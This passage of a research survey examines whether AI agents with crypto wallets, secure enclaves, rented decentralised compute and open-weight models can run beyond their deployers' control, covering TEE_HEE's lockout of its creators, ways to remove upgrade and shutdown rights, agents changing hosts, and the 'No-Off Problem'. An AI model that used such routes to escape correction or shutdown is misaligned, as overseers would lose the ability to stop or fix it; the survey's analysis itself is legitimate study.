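In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, asked how many of the buyers were agents. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the money. Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The looser test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. The tests attributed between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money to agents. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price.

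| Estimate | Coverage | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with Artemis | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | Higher than the screened total | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | Between $0.19 million and $20.3 million |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to about September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which agents apparently spent $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

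Monthly figures vary just as widely. OpenZeppelin cites 24 million dollars in a recent 30-day period, which would be nearly half of what Hodge found in 16 months. Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum* quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who put a 30-day total at 1.6 million dollars after removing wash trades, in which people trade with themselves. Hodge estimates agent spending in 2026 at only 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month.

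Real purchases by agents through x402 have therefore probably come to a few million dollars at most since it launched. This excludes agents that trade tokens or pay by card. The genuine customers mostly buy developer tools. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, lists web scraping at one cent a query, browser sessions and image generation. These sellers also take cards, but x402 lets a buyer try the service once without a subscription. The average payment is about 14 cents based on Visa's totals, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above one dollar made up 95 per cent of the value on Base.

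### What a registry entry proves

An agent that buys from a stranger has no brand or court to rely on. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, offers three public registries that are meant to help:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from those who have dealt with the agent.
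- The validation registry stores the results of checks that the agent has requested, for example from someone who reran its work.

The blockchain shows which key posted an entry and when, and it prevents anyone from quietly altering the entry later, but it can't verify that the entry was true. For example, an agent can register as a careful tax adviser even if its advice is terrible. Hodge notes that the registries also let people declare that they own an agent's address, but nobody verifies the declaration, and most participants don't make one.

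Feedback, like payment counts, is easy to fake because one operator can control many wallets. An operator with 337 wallets could post a good review from each. Allen and colleagues add that honest feedback can arrive too late, since an agent earns a bad reputation only after it has harmed somebody. They also note that victims may not be able to trace a leak of private data to the agent responsible. Reputation also favours older agents. One remedy is to count only reviews and checks from trusted organisations, but buyers then have to rely on those organisations, which conflicts with the standard's title, "Trustless Agents".

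The registries are still useful for finding agents, and how far a check can be trusted depends on the reputation of whoever carried it out. But most standards of this kind are unfinished. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents, of which only two were final.

### Money that its issuer can freeze

Hodge found that the stablecoin USDC made up 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value. An agent that pays this way depends on Circle, which issues USDC, even if nobody else has the agent's key.

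The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses, which Circle controls, and rejects any transfer to or from an address on it. If Circle adds an agent's address, the agent's key still produces valid signatures, but the agent can no longer send or receive USDC. In an x402 purchase, the facilitator's simulation would fail and the seller would refuse the order before doing any work. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. Allen and colleagues confirm that both companies freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

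US law is making this practice mandatory. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it is technically able to obey, and does obey, lawful orders to seize, freeze, destroy or block its tokens. Foreign issuers whose stablecoins trade on US platforms must meet the same condition. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. The Act takes effect by January 2027.

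Ether and bitcoin have no issuer to keep a list of blocked addresses. An agent that holds them avoids this kind of freeze but risks a fall in their price. An agent with 1,800 dollars in bitcoin and a server that costs 300 dollars a month can run for six months. If bitcoin falls by 40 per cent, which is not unusual, the agent can run for less than four. Few x402 sellers would accept bitcoin directly, so the agent would also have to pay to exchange it.

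An agent could keep its savings in ether or bitcoin and buy a little USDC each day. A freeze on its USDC would then affect only a day's spending money, but the savings could still lose value. Language models seem to favour a similar split. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that gave 36 models open-ended choices about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53 per cent of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79 per cent of the time. The choices were hypothetical, and the models may only have repeated what people write about bitcoin.

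### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Set out in full, the wallet companies' claim that an agent with its own money can look after itself needs four premises:

- Only the agent can spend its money.
- Nobody can stop the agent from spending it.
- Someone will sell the agent everything it needs to run.
- An agent that pays its own bills has nobody who can switch it off.

Whether only the agent can spend its money depends on the wallet. Others can spend it too if a company holds the key or an owner holds the main key of a smart account. If a developer might have kept a copy of the key, it is hard to verify that only the agent can spend the money.

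Circle can freeze USDC, so it can stop an agent from spending it. TFTC, a bitcoin publication, argues that x402 payments also run on a network that Coinbase controls. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. A seller can use a different facilitator or do without one, but Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 64 per cent of the payments on Base. An agent that holds ether and pays its suppliers directly is much harder to stop.

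Agents can already buy data and web scraping with only a wallet. Computing power and access to an AI model are harder to buy, because many suppliers require an account tied to a person.

The last premise faces an objection from Allen and colleagues, most of whom belong to the research group IC3. They argue that an administrator can still shut down the server even if the agent pays promptly. This seems clearly to refute the claim that a wallet is enough for independence.

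The best argument for giving an agent a wallet is that it removes the need for a payment card, which all the agent's other services require. If a hosting company bans an agent that holds its own ether, the agent still has its savings and can try another host. But this helps only an agent that can move. If an agent's memory and key exist only on one server and the host deletes them, nobody can spend the money left on the blockchain.

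## Running code that its owner cannot change

Whoever controls an ordinary server can copy an agent's key or rewrite its software. The owner of any single machine can't alter a smart contract, but a language model can't practically run inside one. Developers therefore put the agent's rules and money in a smart contract and run the agent's software in a secure enclave.

### Why the model stays off the blockchain

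A model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Validators would have to repeat all of them and get identical results, which language models don't reliably give. Computers round decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics chips don't all add in the same order. Allen and colleagues note that results sometimes vary even between runs on the same machine.

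An enclave runs the model once. Nvidia's version slows an eight-billion-parameter model by less than 7 per cent and a much larger one hardly at all. An enclave can also keep a private key secret, which a contract cannot. But a contract survives the failure of any one machine. It might hold the agent's savings, cap its spending and list the software versions that may use the agent's key.

### From a measurement to a key

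*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a system from Phala Network, whose cloud service runs software in enclaves. When an enclave starts on an Intel processor, the hardware computes a hash of the first piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The first piece of software then hashes the next before loading it, and so on up to the agent's own program. Together, these hashes are the enclave's measurement.

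For remote attestation, the processor then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. Anyone can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expect. They get the expected measurement by building the program from its published source code, which works only if the build reproduces exactly the same hash. Zhou and colleagues warn that the report covers only the finished program, so if outsiders can't reproduce the build, a developer could publish harmless source code and run something else.

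The agent's software can generate a private key inside the enclave and include the matching public key in the report. This shows that the agent's address belongs to a program with that measurement, and that the deployer never had to handle the key.

The agent's key also has to survive a restart. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) explains that an enclave can encrypt data with a "sealing key" and store it on an ordinary disk. The sealing key depends on both the program's measurement and a secret in that particular processor, so no other program or machine can decrypt the data. If the processor fails, the agent's key is lost and nobody can spend its money.

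Dstack avoids this with a separate key service, which runs in enclaves on several machines. The service holds a root key and calculates each agent's key from it, so it can produce the same key again later. An agent moves to another machine in four steps:

1. The new machine starts the agent's software in an enclave, which produces a signed report.
2. The key service checks the signature and looks up the measurement in a smart contract that lists the approved versions.
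3. If the version is on the list, the service gives the new enclave the same key that the agent had before.
4. The agent decrypts a backup of its memory and carries on with the same address and money.

Neither machine's owner sees the key. An owner could still supply an old backup to make the agent forget recent events, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers store a counter with the data and have the agent reject any backup whose count is too low. If the service copies the root key to every machine, one compromised machine exposes every agent's key. The service can instead split the root key so that several machines have to cooperate to use it.

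### Where the deployer keeps control

Most agents that companies describe as autonomous lack even this protection. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compared seven platforms for such agents and found that the operator fully controlled the software on four of them. The other three offered partial safeguards. Some developers have impersonated their own agents for money.

Nous Research and a team from Teleport and Flashbots tried to rule this out in 2024 with TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X. Its wallet was easy to protect because the software generated the key inside an enclave. The X account took more work because the agent's creators already knew the password. The enclave's software logged in to the agent's email and X accounts and replaced both passwords with new ones that only it could access. It then removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions that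 could have let a person back in. The team chose an email provider that allowed accounts with no recovery option.

The creators could no longer post as TEE_HEE, but they kept other kinds of control. They planned for the enclave to release the passwords to them after seven days, and because the agent ran on one machine, they wrote, "we can simply pull the power plug". The agent sent its questions to a model through an outside company, OpenRouter, and the team took it on trust that OpenRouter passed on the real answers.

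A deployer who wants to be truly locked out has to give up every form of control in the table.

| What the deployer may keep | What it allows | The cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| The right to approve upgrades | Installing a version that reveals the key or pursues other goals | Nobody can fix a bug |
| An administrator login | Inspecting or changing the running software | Nobody can repair the agent after a fault |
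| Recovery of email and web accounts | Taking the accounts back | A lost password means a lost account |
| The account that pays for an outside model | Cutting off the agent's reasoning | The agent has to pay a supplier itself or run an open-weight model |
| Control of the key service | Withholding the agent's key after a restart | The agent depends on whoever else runs the service |
| The contract for the machine | Switching the machine off | The agent has to find and pay its own hosts |

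Upgrade rights are easy to overlook because they don't interfere with attestation. If the deployer alone controls the list of approved versions, they can add one that prints the private key. The enclave will produce a valid report for that version, and the key service will release the key. Dstack lets an agent's contract require signatures from several people, such as developers, security auditors and community representatives. This stops the deployer from acting alone, but the group still has override power.

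Removing upgrade rights altogether is risky because even a small correction changes the code's measurement, and the key service would not release the key to the corrected version. Hu and Rong write that the deployers of agents on Spore.fun cannot terminate them unilaterally. This is true only if the deployers have given up both the upgrade rights and control of the machines.

When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, the enclave can't prove what those servers computed. Grigor and colleagues tested "Web Proofs", in which a notary service certifies the record of an encrypted exchange with a website. This shows that an answer came from the model company and that the agent's host didn't alter it. Calls typically took up to three times as long. The company could still run a different model from the one it advertises, and the host could delay or suppress an answer.

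### Proofs and repeated execution

An enclave's report is only as reliable as its hardware. Two other methods can check a computation without special hardware, but they cost more.

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The model's owner first publishes a hash of the model. Each answer then comes with a proof that a model with that hash produced it, and a smart contract can check the proof with far less computation than running the model would take. Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a powerful server took about a minute to produce a proof for a network of 18 million parameters, more than 400 times smaller than the eight-billion-parameter model. Newer systems can handle language models, but Allen and colleagues consider them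 early-stage.

With repeated execution, someone posts an answer along with a deposit, and others have a limited time to rerun the computation and object. If two parties disagree, both submit the state of the computation at its halfway point to a smart contract. If the states match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it's in the first. Repeating this halving thirty times narrows a billion steps to one, which the contract can run itself. Whoever was wrong loses their deposit. This method costs little when nobody objects. However, rounding can make two honest answers differ. One remedy is to accept any answer within an agreed margin of error.

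| Method | Cost | What it guarantees | Who can see the agent's private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Under 7 per cent extra for an eight-billion-parameter model | The named program produced the answer, if the hardware is sound | Nobody, if the hardware is sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About a minute for an 18-million-parameter network | The answer follows from the published model and the input | Whoever produces the proof |
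| Repeated execution | At least one rerun, plus a waiting period | Someone will catch a wrong answer if an honest checker reruns it in time | Everyone who reruns a step that uses it |
| Multi-party computation | About five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model | The participants get the result without seeing each other's data, unless too many collude | No participant alone |

Proofs and reruns can show that a host was honest, but they don't stop it from reading the agent's key. Nous Research argues that only an enclave can give an agent exclusive control of its property. That claim seems too strong, since several machines can each hold part of a key and sign payments together. But running the whole agent that way is far too slow, so in practice a language-model agent still needs an enclave.

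### An identity made from a key

Attestation ties an agent's identity to a processor, whereas *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) ties it to the agent's own key. A standard function expands the private key into 416 numbers, which become the weights of a tiny neural network. The network has five inputs, 16 internal units that feed back into one another, and five outputs, so it needs (5 × 16) + (16 × 16) + (16 × 5) = 416 weights.

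When the agent registers on the Solana blockchain, a zero-knowledge proof shows that its public key and the hash of its weights come from the same private key. At each later step, another proof shows that a network with that hash computed the agent's new state from its previous one, and the agent signs the result. If someone swaps in another network, the hash no longer matches and the blockchain program rejects the step.

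Suzuki ran the agent for 2.36 days on a Solana test network. The program rejected none of the agent's steps during the run, though the host had to resume the agent twice. In a separate test, the program rejected a substituted network as intended.

This is good evidence that the method works for a tiny network, but it would be hard to extend to a language model. Suzuki's weights are effectively random and never trained, but a language model gets its abilities from training, so nobody could generate its weights from a key. The method also doesn't make the agent independent, since Suzuki acknowledges that the operator, whose computer holds the private key, can halt or seize the agent.

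*AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative called CrossGuard, which ties each agent's identity to its enclave and records the attestations on a blockchain. Enclaves on Intel and AMD processors can then verify each other. CrossGuard can work for full-size agents, but only if the enclaves are secure.

### Known weaknesses

An enclave's measurement identifies a program but doesn't distinguish between copies of it. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains and found new cloning flaws in three working networks. On Phala, an operator could run two copies of a program under the same address and choose which one answered a request. On Secret Network, a second copy could answer from a different set of data. On Ten, an operator could run extra copies to improve its chances of being chosen to publish the next batch of transactions. A trading agent's operator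 might use such a flaw to give two copies different news and publish only the decision the operator preferred. One solution is to record every change of state on the blockchain, but then the agent can't work faster than the blockchain. Wilde and colleagues reported the flaws and suggested fixes to the developers of all three networks.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says that the first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also worked on the latest ones. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under 1,000 dollars and that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Allen and colleagues trace the weakness to chipmakers' decision to give up some of the physical protection that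 earlier enclaves had in order to protect much larger memories at low cost.

A stolen attestation key lets an attacker sign a report for a machine that has no working enclave. A key service that accepts the report would then send an agent's private key to a machine whose owner can read it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar demonstration, in which the WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed that its enclaves share.

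Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Both companies designed their server enclaves to resist malicious software, not someone with physical access. Secret Network told users that neither data nor funds were at risk and that they didn't need to do anything. After WireTap, Phala said it would move away from the affected Intel technology, SGX, and that dstack was safe because it didn't use SGX. But dstack runs on Intel's newer TDX, which TEE.fail also defeats. In response to TEE.fail, Phala promoted a scheme that accepts only listed processors in verified data centres.

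Such schemes address a gap in attestation. Flashbots points out that an attestation report gives no evidence of where a processor is, so the server could be in somebody's basement. A second signature from the data centre's operator would help, but it would make the agent depend on a cloud company again and exclude many of the independent owners who rent out machines on open markets.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that software weaknesses let someone who controls a server with AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP enclaves forge reports without physical tampering. The forged reports can even state that the processor has the latest security updates. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws and published a security notice.

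*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) identified five vulnerabilities, one of which let a host take over an enclave completely. Intel sent customers fixes before the findings became public. Another group showed that a host may be able to infer secrets from the way a program uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that developers can prevent this by following its programming guidance, while AMD's *TDXRay* says such attacks are already known and that its enclaves don't protect against them. If an agent's deployer has given up upgrade rights, nobody can rewrite the agent's software to follow Intel's guidance.

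### Spreading trust over several designs

*Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes TeeDAO, a system meant to limit the damage from any one flaw. It splits a secret, such as a wallet key, among enclaves of different designs. The prototype uses Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, a Chinese design. The machines vote on which machines may join, and they remove any whose maker has declared its enclave unsafe. They also regularly replace their shares of the secret, so shares stolen earlier become useless.

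In a group of 61 machines, any 21 shares reveal the secret, so Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can't break into more than 20 enclaves at once. That assumption is demanding because if the group uses only three enclave designs, at least 21 machines share one of them, and a flaw that exposed every enclave of that design would reveal the secret. To avoid this, the group would need at least four designs or versions that don't share flaws. Physical attacks are less of a threat, because an attacker would have to reach machines in many places.

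TeeDAO takes less than 18 per cent longer than ordinary multi-party computation, but that is already very slow, so TeeDAO is much better suited to guarding an agent's key than to running its model.

### Who is still trusted

Developers often call these systems "trustless". In fact, someone who relies on an agent in an enclave has to trust several parties:

- The chipmaker could sign a report for a fake enclave. Allen and colleagues note that the design can't rule out a manufacturer doing this secretly with a spy agency.
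- Whoever has physical access to the machine could extract its keys.
- The authors of the enclave's operating system and key service could leave a flaw in them, by accident or on purpose.
- The people who control the list of approved versions could replace the agent's software.
- The company that serves an outside model could change its answers.

"Trustless" is accurate only in a narrow sense: if the deployer has given up all control, users no longer have to trust the deployer.

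Even if all these parties are honest, attestation shows only which program is running, and that program may be badly designed. Allen and colleagues add that a hash identifies a model without showing that it is trustworthy, and that nobody has a generally effective way to find backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an enclave that runs a published safety filter around a private agent and signs a hash of each request and reply. Users can then check that the filter processed the reply, but not that it caught everything harmful.

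An agent can also behave badly because of what it reads. If a malicious message tricks an agent into giving away its money, the agent's code does not change and its attestation remains valid.

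## Renting computers, models and storage without an account

An enclave can prevent a machine's owner from accessing an agent's key, but the agent still has to find an owner who will rent it a machine. On a decentralised compute market, it can rent one with only a wallet, without an account holder who can sign a contract.

### One job on Akash

Akash, one of the best-known of these markets, has no machines of its own. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* describes it as a marketplace that matches people who have spare computing power, called providers, with people who need it, called tenants. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out what happens to a job:

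1. The tenant posts an order to Akash's blockchain. It lists the processors, memory and disk space the job needs and the highest price the tenant will pay, and it comes with a deposit of at least about five dollars.
2. Providers have about five minutes to bid. Their software does this automatically, and most bids arrive within two minutes.
3. The tenant accepts a bid. This creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine.
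4. The tenant sends the full instructions, including the software's settings, straight to the provider. The provider's machine downloads the software and starts it, usually within a minute.
5. The blockchain holds the deposit in escrow, and the provider earns a little of it with each new block, about every six seconds.

On Akash Network, a machine priced at one cent per block costs six dollars an hour, so the minimum deposit of five dollars lasts 50 minutes. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that holding the deposit in escrow avoids a separate transfer at every block. Providers also put down a deposit with each bid and get it back when the bid closes.

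An Akash lease ends when the tenant closes it, the provider closes it or the deposit runs out. If the deposit runs out, the software stops immediately, without warning from Akash, and the tenant has to start again with a new order. Akash says providers rarely close leases, but any provider can, and the tenant then gets back only the unspent deposit. A provider can therefore override the tenant on its own machine, just as AWS can on its servers.

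Unlike the hosts that the Delft students dealt with in 2016, Akash has an interface for programs, so an agent doesn't need to fill in order forms. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* describes AkashGuard, which won third place at a hackathon in February 2026. It checks a group of services every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose failures. If the model is more than 70 per cent confident, AkashGuard closes the lease, posts a new order, accepts a bid and waits until the replacement works. This hackathon entry is good evidence that software can change hosts without a person, but little evidence of how reliably it would do so over a year.

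### Checking that the machine did the work

Akash's blockchain records the lease and the payments but can't detect whether the provider ran the job properly. Providers describe their own hardware. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* advises tenants to check a provider's uptime and comments in a chat group, and says they can choose to accept bids only from audited providers. Providers lock up tokens only while they have open bids or leases, so a dishonest one has no permanent deposit to lose. A 2026 engineering proposal, republished by the validator company Polkachu, says tenants have "no trustworthy, on-chain signal for provider quality or authenticity".

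The tenant's main protection is that it pays in tiny instalments. If the machine is slow or stops working, the tenant can close the lease and lose only a few cents. This doesn't help if the provider runs the job perfectly but copies the agent's memory, or reads a private key the tenant put in the settings.

Other markets check machines more closely. According to Hu and Rong, io.net groups machines from many owners into clusters and rewards the owners for verified uptime and performance. Those checks can show that a machine is on and fast enough, but not which program it ran. Proving that requires attestation from enclaves like Phala's. Akash has started to offer enclaves too, but Simplify's company profile *Akash Network* reports that tenants who requested one had no proof that they got it, because Akash was still building the attestation tools.

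Allen and colleagues point out another way to cheat. If a market paid extra for machines with fast connections to each other, an owner could rent out one large machine as many small ones, even though the small ones would be worth less to the tenant than the large one.

### How much computing there is, and what it costs

Akash is tiny by cloud industry standards. Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 graphics chips (GPUs) and average utilisation of 60 per cent for 2025. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari, gives an average of 334 GPUs from 58 providers for the first quarter of 2026, with 84 in use. That is a quarter of them, although TokenPost puts utilisation at 33.7 per cent. Capacity had fallen by more than half in three months. The network had 249 GPUs by 23 June, 119 of them in use,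 according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT*.

Tenants spent $253,250 on leases in that first quarter, 45 per cent less than in the quarter before, even though new leases rose by 27 per cent. The new jobs were probably small. Javed reports that total spending on Akash had just passed $5 million, whereas AWS takes in tens of billions every quarter. The only comparable figure for io.net is its own claim of over 300,000 verified GPUs, and TXID News calls io.net's utilisation numbers opaque.

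These markets advertise large savings over AWS. Allen and colleagues quote 50 to 70 per cent for Theta, another network, and 70 to 85 per cent for Akash. Plisio, which sells cryptocurrency payment services, lists an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $1.40 an hour on Akash and $4.33 at AWS. But AWS is an expensive benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the ordinary price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Akash is about 40 per cent cheaper than the March price, and its tenants don't have to commit to a year.

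SemiAnalysis also found that GPUs for rent without a long contract had sold out. Most of Akash's GPUs stood idle in the same quarter, which is odd if they were so much cheaper. Buyers may have wanted different GPU models, or they may not have trusted the providers.

Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has mostly shown decentralised computing is feasible, without rigorously comparing total costs. They consider dollars per GPU-hour misleading because users of a language model need tokens, not hours. If a chip at $1.40 an hour spends half its time waiting for data over a slow connection, an hour of useful work costs $2.80, more than the ordinary contract price. They want networks to publish at least the bandwidth between machines. Running a trained model needs much less communication than training one, so they think the best use for these markets is running models on jobs that can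 wait, such as summarising meetings.

### Three ways to get a model

An agent with a machine still needs a model, and it can get one in three ways.

| Source of the model | Who can cut the agent off | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model company's own interface | The company, or whoever holds the account | Switch to another company, if somebody opens an account |
| A reseller that takes cryptocurrency | The reseller, and also the model company if the model is closed | Pay another reseller |
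| An open-weight model on a rented machine | The machine's owner | Rent another machine and load the model again |

An agent can buy through a reseller instead of opening an account in its own name. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. No model company can cut Venice off, because the models are open. A reseller of GPT or Claude is itself a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies can cut off all its users at once.

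An agent is most independent when it runs its own model, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but large models need a lot of hardware. Allen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, can run on 16 H100s. At SemiAnalysis' price, that would cost about 27,000 dollars a month, and it would take 6 per cent of all the GPUs that Akash had in June. Sixteen H100s usually occupy two machines joined by a very fast link, and Akash only began adding support for such links in 2026. Smaller models need much less hardware. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, mention a compressed model of 27 billion parameters that runs on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer.

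In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by some months. That gap would hardly affect an agent that answers email or buys data, but it might cost money for one that trades against other agents or competes with them for freelance work. For most agents a reseller of open-weight models is probably the sensible choice, because it costs little and another reseller can supply the identical model if the first refuses.

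### Models trained by strangers

Open-weight models depend on companies willing to publish them. If those companies stopped, agents could keep using the old models but would fall further behind, unless somebody could train new ones without a company's data centre.

The main obstacle to training a model over the internet is communication. In ordinary training, each GPU works through a share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then average their results before the next step, so they all wait for the slowest. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of changes comes to 144 gigabytes. Links between neighbouring GPUs in a data centre carry several terabits per second and can move that in under a second, while a one-gigabit internet connection takes about 19 minutes.

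A method called DiLoCo makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps before the sites average their copies. Participants trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, from scratch over the public internet using a variant of DiLoCo that also shrinks each exchange by storing the numbers less precisely. They did not have to trust each other, and an incentive system rewarded them for their contributions. Allen and colleagues know of no larger model that a decentralised network has trained in this way.

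The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Separate machines can produce these attempts with little communication, so the method suits a scattered network. Hu and Rong describe INTELLECT-2's network as a "permissionless swarm".

Both projects show that such training works for models of a useful size, but its efficiency is much less clear. Allen and colleagues note that Covenant-72B's report compares its communication with that of earlier decentralised projects, but doesn't compare its efficiency with training in a single data centre. Nobody has shown that these methods work for the largest models, which have trillions of parameters.

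Hu and Rong take the term "No-Off Problem" from a 2024 paper by Long, who used it to mean that no single party can halt a model that many people train together. Before release, a company training an open-weight model can stop halfway, or test the finished model and decide not to publish it. A collective project may have nobody who can make those decisions for everyone, though participants can leave one by one, and the project fails if enough of them do. Once people have copies of the complete weights, nobody can recall an open-weight model, whether it was trained by a company or a collective.

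A collective could also divide the weights so that no participant ever has them all. The model would then run only while enough participants stayed connected, so it would be easier to stop than a published model, as long as enough participants agreed to stop it.

### Where the memory goes

An agent that expects to change hosts has to keep its memory somewhere other than the rented machine. Storage networks such as Filecoin and Arweave pay independent computer owners to hold files, and several owners hold copies in case one disappears. An agent would encrypt its notes first, because strangers will store them. The network names each file by a hash of its contents instead of by its location, so the agent can fetch the file from any machine that has it and recalculate the hash to check that nobody has changed it.

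Storage owners might take the money and delete the file. Hu and Rong mention "proof-of-replication", which Filecoin uses to make owners show that they hold a separate physical copy. Owners who keep passing such checks earn tokens.

To recover its memory on a new machine, the agent needs the hash of the latest version and the key to decrypt that version. It can post the hash on a blockchain, where anyone can read it, but it has to get the key from somewhere private, such as the key service that dstack runs in enclaves. If the agent loses the key, it can't read the stored copies.

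An agent also has to pay for storage. Filecoin's storage contracts last for a fixed period, so an agent that runs out of money may eventually lose its stored memory as well as the computer it rents. Arweave charges once, in advance, and puts most of the money into a fund for future storage. For that fund to last for centuries, the price of storage has to keep falling.

### When it is still the same agent

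*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes an agent meant to carry out a dead person's will. It must remain the same agent even though, over ten years, it might replace its host a hundred times and its model twenty times. The design separates the signed will, which nobody can change after the death, from the agent's growing memory and from the model that interprets both. Each change to the memory adds an entry to a chain on Ethereum, and every entry contains a hash of the one before. This prevents anyone from secretly deleting a memory, restoring an old version or continuing the chain in two directions. The chain stores only hashes, so it can't be used to recover a memory if every copy of the file is gone.

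The design's rule for new models is that "the agent may become more capable; it may not become someone else". This is harder to guarantee than an unbroken chain. Suppose the will says to support good causes in its author's home town. One model might give the money to a food bank, and its successor might spend it on a football club. The agent would then be a different benefactor, even though its key, will and memory were all in order.

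A private key is the clearest way for anyone who does business with the agent to identify it. If the agent changes its model but keeps its key, its address, money and reputation stay the same. If somebody copies its memory without the key, the copy may talk exactly like the original, but it can't spend the original's money. When two machines have the key, it no longer identifies a single agent, because both copies can sign for the same address, and they will start to differ as soon as they have different experiences.

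Hu and Rong cite Douglas and colleagues, who argue that a machine mind has several possible boundaries, including the single running copy, the model and the persona. In experiments, Douglas and colleagues found that an AI system's incentives and willingness to cooperate depend on which boundary applies. There may be no single right boundary. A creditor mainly needs to know who has the key, while somebody trying to stop the agent has to find every running copy.

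### How permissionless these markets are

Akash's ordering process has no identity check, and Plisio calls the market permissionless. But most people don't use the blockchain directly. Akash Network's *How Funding Works* distinguishes a managed website from one where users keep their own keys. Tenants can pay by card on the Akash website, but card payments require a cardholder and a bank.

Since March 2026, Akash tenants have paid for leases with ACT, a nontransferable credit worth about one dollar. An agent with its own wallet can get ACT without a card by destroying AKT, Akash's own token. An agent that earns USDC has to exchange some of it for AKT before it can rent anything this way.

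Companies also run many of the gateways that programs use to reach blockchains and storage networks, and they can block requests from particular addresses or countries. An agent could avoid gateways by running the network's software itself, but it would have to rent more computing power to do so.

The protocol doesn't require providers to bid on an anonymous tenant's order, and a provider worried about the law could decline to bid or close the lease. One refusal matters little if dozens of other providers will take the job, but an agent that needs 16 H100s will probably find few providers that have them.

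Akash's supply of high-end GPUs has depended heavily on Overclock Labs, the company that created the network. Overclock Labs brought in more than 1,100 of them through incentive programmes, according to a funding proposal on Polkachu. The proposal was to use Akash's community fund to extend contracts for the most heavily used chips and prevent a drop in capacity. Akash is now trying to recruit people with gaming GPUs at home, which would add many small suppliers but wouldn't replace the H100s.

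Token holders can also change the market's rules. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reports that 97.3 per cent of the votes cast by 2 November 2026 favoured moving AKT to the Solana blockchain. Moving the marketplace will take another vote, which has not been scheduled. Holders have two years to move their tokens over a one-way bridge. An agent that holds AKT and has no owner would have to learn of the change and move its tokens in time without help.

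## Paying its own way: the arithmetic, and what deployed agents have earned

An agent with a wallet can rent a computer, query a model and store its memory without opening an account, but it must pay for each. Without a sponsor, it can therefore keep running only while its income covers its spending or its savings last.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least covers its operating costs over the same period. They divide the costs into five parts:

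expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

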